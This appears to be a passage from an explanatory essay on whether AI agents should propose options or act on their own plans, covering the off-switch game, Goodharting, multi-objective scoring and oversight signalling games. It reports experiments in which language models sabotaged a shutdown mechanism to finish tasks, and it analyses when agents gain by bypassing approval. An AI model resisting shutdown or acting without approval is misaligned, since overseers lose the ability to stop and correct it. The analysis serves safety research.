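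The programme turns to bargaining theory for disagreements that discussion can't resolve. Its 2024 call for research proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, asks among other things for ways to explore a Pareto front and find a policy that carries out a bargaining solution. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from training AI systems to building verification tools, because AI has advanced faster than expected. She also considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely to come in time. The plan still treats how to combine people's preferences as a research problem, including when those preferences are only partly known.

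A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing a plan that everyone prefers to having no agreement. The best known, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is to choose the plan with the largest product of people's gains. The finance director and the head of personnel from the first section put weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on money. Suppose the firm will use plan E if they can't agree.

| Plan | Finance director's gain over E | Head of personnel's gain over E | Product |
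|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | −1.2 | Ruled out |
| B | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.44 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.16 |
| D | −0.8 | 2.8 | Ruled out |

The rule picks B, but it can only choose from the plans on the list. If the agent leaves out B, the rule picks C, which is 2.2 points worse for the finance director and only 0.2 better for the head of personnel. Both might think the result is fair, since they agreed to the rule and it worked as intended.

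In the scheme davidad sketched, the people affected would review a proposed policy before anyone acted on it. They would receive one report on the policy and another on what would happen without it, then decide by a method such as a weighted vote. Comparing the policy with doing nothing guards against an adviser that always seeks approval. It wouldn't reveal that plan B is missing, because C is better than E for both people. To expose the omission, the finance director would need his own planner to find B and the right to add it to the list.

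## Is it safer for an agent to offer options than to act on its best plan?

An agent that earns no commission can still harm the office manager if it maximises the wrong score. Suppose it scores money and staff time but not the safety of the servers, and it can speed up the move by packing the servers more hastily. Each hour it cuts adds 1 point to its score. Cutting x hours also creates a risk to the servers that reduces the manager's gain by x²/10 points, so her true gain is x − x²/10.

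| Hours cut | Gain in the agent's score | True gain for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | −7.5 |

A weak planner that can cut at most five hours does her some good, but a stronger one that cuts 15 leaves her worse off than if it had cut none. Researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Testing the plan again, which helps against the optimizer's curse, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the new test would leave out the servers too.

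A small error in the weights can also lead to an extreme plan. In the ten-step job described earlier, where money and time always add up to 1,023, an agent that sets the weight on money at 0.51 takes money at every step and leaves no time. A principal whose true weight on money is 0.49 loses only about 20 points out of a possible 522, but someone who needs some of each gets a plan she can't use.

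### Several scores or one?

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert recommend giving an agent several objectives so that each limits the harm it can do in pursuit of the others. An agent that maximises only happiness might keep people in a comfortable prison, but a separate objective for autonomy would count against that plan. They cite a 2017 argument by Vamplew and colleagues that aligning AI with human values is a multi-objective problem. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) restate the case in *Adaptive Alignment*, drawing on Hayes and colleagues' objections to fixing the objectives' weights in advance.

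This protects only what is on the list, so an objective for staff morale would not protect the servers. Smith and colleagues also warn that extra objectives can make an agent harder to predict, and that an agent with conflicting objectives might have an incentive to remove one of them.

Others think one reward is enough. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception and language. This is a claim about how capable an agent could become, so it could be true even of an agent with the wrong reward.

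A reader commenting on the essay by Smith and colleagues objects more directly that an agent is still maximising one number if it combines its scores with a formula and picks the plan with the highest result. The commenter still sees advantages in keeping the scores separate, because a person can inspect them and can change the formula while the agent is running. Both advantages depend on somebody looking at the scores, so they are better reasons for showing people the trade-offs than for using any particular formula.

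Harland and colleagues propose that the agent make the changes itself. It would train policies for many trade-offs, start with a default, and switch when a user's face or voice suggested displeasure. They haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that an agent reviewing its own behaviour could hide problems. The agent would also change course only after the user had experienced something she disliked, which is too late if it has already broken a server.

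### Cautious trade-offs

If an agent has to combine its scores without asking anyone, it can use a formula that gives losses more weight than gains. Smith and colleagues call their version soft maximin. As a gain grows, each extra point adds less, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially. Exponential utility, which appeared earlier as a model of caution about risk, has the same shape. With a = 1, and with 1 added so that no change scores 0, it is:

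u(x) = 1 − exp(−x)

Here x is the change in one objective. Suppose one plan gains 4 points of money and loses 2 of server safety, and another gains 1 point of money and leaves safety unchanged. If we simply add the changes, the first plan has the higher total, 2 against 1. With the cautious function, the first plan scores 0.98 − 6.39 = −5.41 and the second scores 0.63.

In 2021 the team tested its approach on BreakableBottles, a small simulated task in which an agent must deliver bottles without dropping and breaking them. Earlier agents had to reach a minimum safety score before they could pursue performance. An agent that made cautious trade-offs between safety and performance solved the task faster than they did, and in some circumstances was also safer. This is an early result on a toy problem, and the designers knew what could go wrong and had already built a score for it.

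The agent's choice also depends on the units. If it divides every score in the example by ten, the first plan scores 0.108 and the second 0.095, so the agent now accepts the loss of safety. Smith and colleagues list this calibration problem as unsolved, along with the choice of a zero point from which to measure losses. An agent with many objectives and a very cautious formula may rate every action as worse than doing nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that this could be a good time to ask a person.

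### When does an agent gain by asking?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the choice between acting on a plan and proposing it first. An agent is trying to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how much she would value its plan. It can carry out the plan at once, which bypasses her control; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and let her either allow it or switch the agent off.

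Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A person who never errs allows the plan only when it is good, so asking her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the plan is good with probability p, the averages are:

Acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Asking: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

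Asking is better than acting when her error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the agent's error rate if it acts alone. With p = 0.6, asking is better if she errs less than 40% of the time.

| Agent's confidence in the plan | Acting | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs 5% of the time | Asking is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
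| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. This result requires the person's decision to depend on how good the plan is. If the switch went off at random, for example because of lightning, the agent would have no reason to leave it working.

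Acting alone, as in the last row of the table, can be harmless or dangerous. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should be confident that it ought to drive there safely, and it shouldn't let the toddler turn it off. But an agent that is 99% confident and right only 60% of the time will also act alone. It then gets 2 on average, when it would have got 5.5 by asking someone who errs 5% of the time. An agent that leaves out the servers is overconfident in the same way if it treats its score as everything the manager wants.

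Designers can't solve this by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent is less useful because it can no longer identify which plan is worth proposing. The loss is greater when it has more plans to choose from.

Asking also becomes less attractive if the agent may misunderstand the reply. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant confuses "yes" with "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better on average.

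Neth adds that the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule may avoid information because the information could mislead it. In the example with p = 0.6 and r(p) = p², such an agent would rather do nothing than ask a person who errs more than about 26% of the time. Avoiding the question is safe here because acting without permission is worth even less to the agent, at −2.8. Neth also points out that no part of the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a decision rule of this kind. The game shows an idealised agent's incentives and does not predict how a deployed model will behave.

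### Learning from forced choices

The off-switch game takes the agent's uncertainty as given. Benavoli and colleagues ask how that uncertainty would arise if the agent had to learn a person's preferences from her choices. She first tells the agent which option she prefers in each of several pairs. The agent estimates her utility function from these answers and then proposes a change from the current arrangement. It can make the change immediately, do nothing, or defer to her.

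| | Agent has no uncertainty about her utility | Agent is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on her errors and the agent's uncertainty |

These results first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). The bottom row is why Benavoli and colleagues want agents to represent uncertainty explicitly. An agent that has only a single best estimate of her utility treats her every disagreement as a mistake. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, such an agent never deferred. Agents that estimated their uncertainty did defer, and three ways of approximating it led to similar decisions. A rough estimate of uncertainty was enough, which partly answers Neth's concern that exact updating takes too much computation.

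Forced choices make a person look less reliable than she is. Suppose the manager has no ranking of A and D, but the agent makes her pick one each time. Benavoli and colleagues model this by letting her weight on money vary around an average from one choice to the next. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, her weight is above 7/15 about 63% of the time, so she picks A that often and D the other 37%. Her answers vary because A and D involve a real trade-off, and she would almost never pick the dominated plan E over B.

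If an agent is certain that her weight is 0.5, it values A at 6 and D at 5.5. It expects a value of 6 if it carries out A and about 5.8 if it lets her choose, so it carries out A without asking. By its calculation, this prevents a mistake, but choosing D would not have been a mistake by her own standards.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to say that neither option is better, and that agents should learn several utility functions for one person. They argue that current alignment methods are flawed from the start because they usually require people to pick one of two answers from a language model.

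The argument is strongest for an agent with no uncertainty. If the agent instead thinks the manager's average weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and that her weight varies around that average as before, then carrying out A is worth 6 and letting her choose is worth about 7.2. The agent therefore still asks, even though it treats some of her answers as errors. Forced choices weaken its reason to defer but don't always remove it.

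The remedy also doesn't guarantee that the agent will defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with several utility functions, deferring to a person who never errs is never dominated, but carrying out A may not be dominated either. The agent then has no reason to prefer deferring, so designers would have to add a rule that it defers when it can't rank its options. And if the person sometimes errs while the agent has no uncertainty, deferring is still dominated, however many utility functions the agent has learned.

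Even a small penalty for communicating can change the result. Benavoli and colleagues show that if messages carry a penalty, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never errs. In the earlier example, an agent that is 99% confident gains only 0.1 by asking such a person. If it deducts 0.3 for her time, as the agent did for each extra plan on a menu, it will act alone. For high-stakes plans, the designer may therefore have to require approval rather than let the agent decide whether asking is worth the penalty.

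An agent that asks for approval must also obey when the person says stop. Benavoli and colleagues argue that no fixed bonus for obeying is large enough. If obeying is worth 100 points, an agent with unfinished tasks worth 101 does better by disobeying. They propose giving the instruction to stop strict priority, so that the agent uses the value of tasks only to choose among plans that obey it. They accept that strict priority can go wrong with vaguer rules, such as "do not kill". An agent that put this rule above everything could never drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

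In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Newer models have since replaced these three. Most models in the experiments resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. The off-switch game doesn't explain this difference, so a model can fail to defer for reasons unrelated to how certain it is.

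### Can the person recognise a bad plan?

The value of approval depends on the person's error rate, which can be high if she doesn't understand the plan. Suppose she accepts 68% of good plans and 56% of bad ones, the rates Sukkerd and colleagues found for people who saw a single robot route. Asking would then yield 0.6 × 6.8 − 0.4 × 5.6 = 1.84, slightly less than the 2 points from acting. If she instead accepts 89% of good plans and 25% of bad ones, the rates for people who also saw alternatives and an explanation, asking would yield 4.34. These figures are only an illustration, since a poor delivery route isn't a harmful plan, but they suggest that asking someone to approve one unexplained plan may add little safety.

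The agent may also know something about its plan that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

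| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without describing the code, the user should let it run only on version 2.0, which yields an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even an assistant acting in the interests of a perfectly rational user can have a reason to act without asking her.

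If the assistant instead says which kind of code it has, the user can allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to her without any loss. A menu that explains each plan's risks gives her some of that information. Partial explanations are less dependable, since Garber and colleagues also show that limited communication, or giving the person more information of her own, can sometimes make the agent defer less.

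An agent that often asks for approval can make each request less informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item at high speed. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and only the robot's sensors can detect the damage. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so the grab is worth 49 to her on average. If she learns nothing new from a request, she will approve it. The robot expects this, so it doesn't give up 100 points to ask, even when it has detected damage.

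She would stop the robot if she thought the chance of damage was above about 34%. If it asks before every grab, a request leaves her estimate at 30%, so she approves them all. If it asks before every dangerous grab but only one safe grab in ten, a request raises her estimate to 81%, and she stops it. Tong shows that the person and the robot can partly overcome the problem over repeated rounds, as the person sees the results and learns what a request means. The model gives a good reason why even a careful person might approve routine requests without examining them, but it doesn't measure how often people do.

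A menu also offers less protection when all its plans come from the same agent, because they may share a flaw. Suppose each of three plans has a 40% chance of being harmful and the manager always recognises which ones are. If the plans' flaws are independent, the chance that all three are harmful is 6.4%. If the only possible flaw is one that all three would share, such as leaving the servers in an unlocked van, the chance is 40%.

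| What the agent does | Average value if flaws are unrelated | Average value if all plans share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out one plan | 2 | 2 |
| Proposes one plan that she can reject | 6 | 6 |
| Offers three plans and she must pick one | 8.72 | 2 |
| Offers three plans or none | 9.36 | 6 |

If all three plans share a flaw, a menu that the manager can't refuse is no safer than letting the agent act on its best plan. Only the right to reject every plan can protect her, and only if she can see the flaw from the menu. Independent planners and critics can make a shared flaw less likely.
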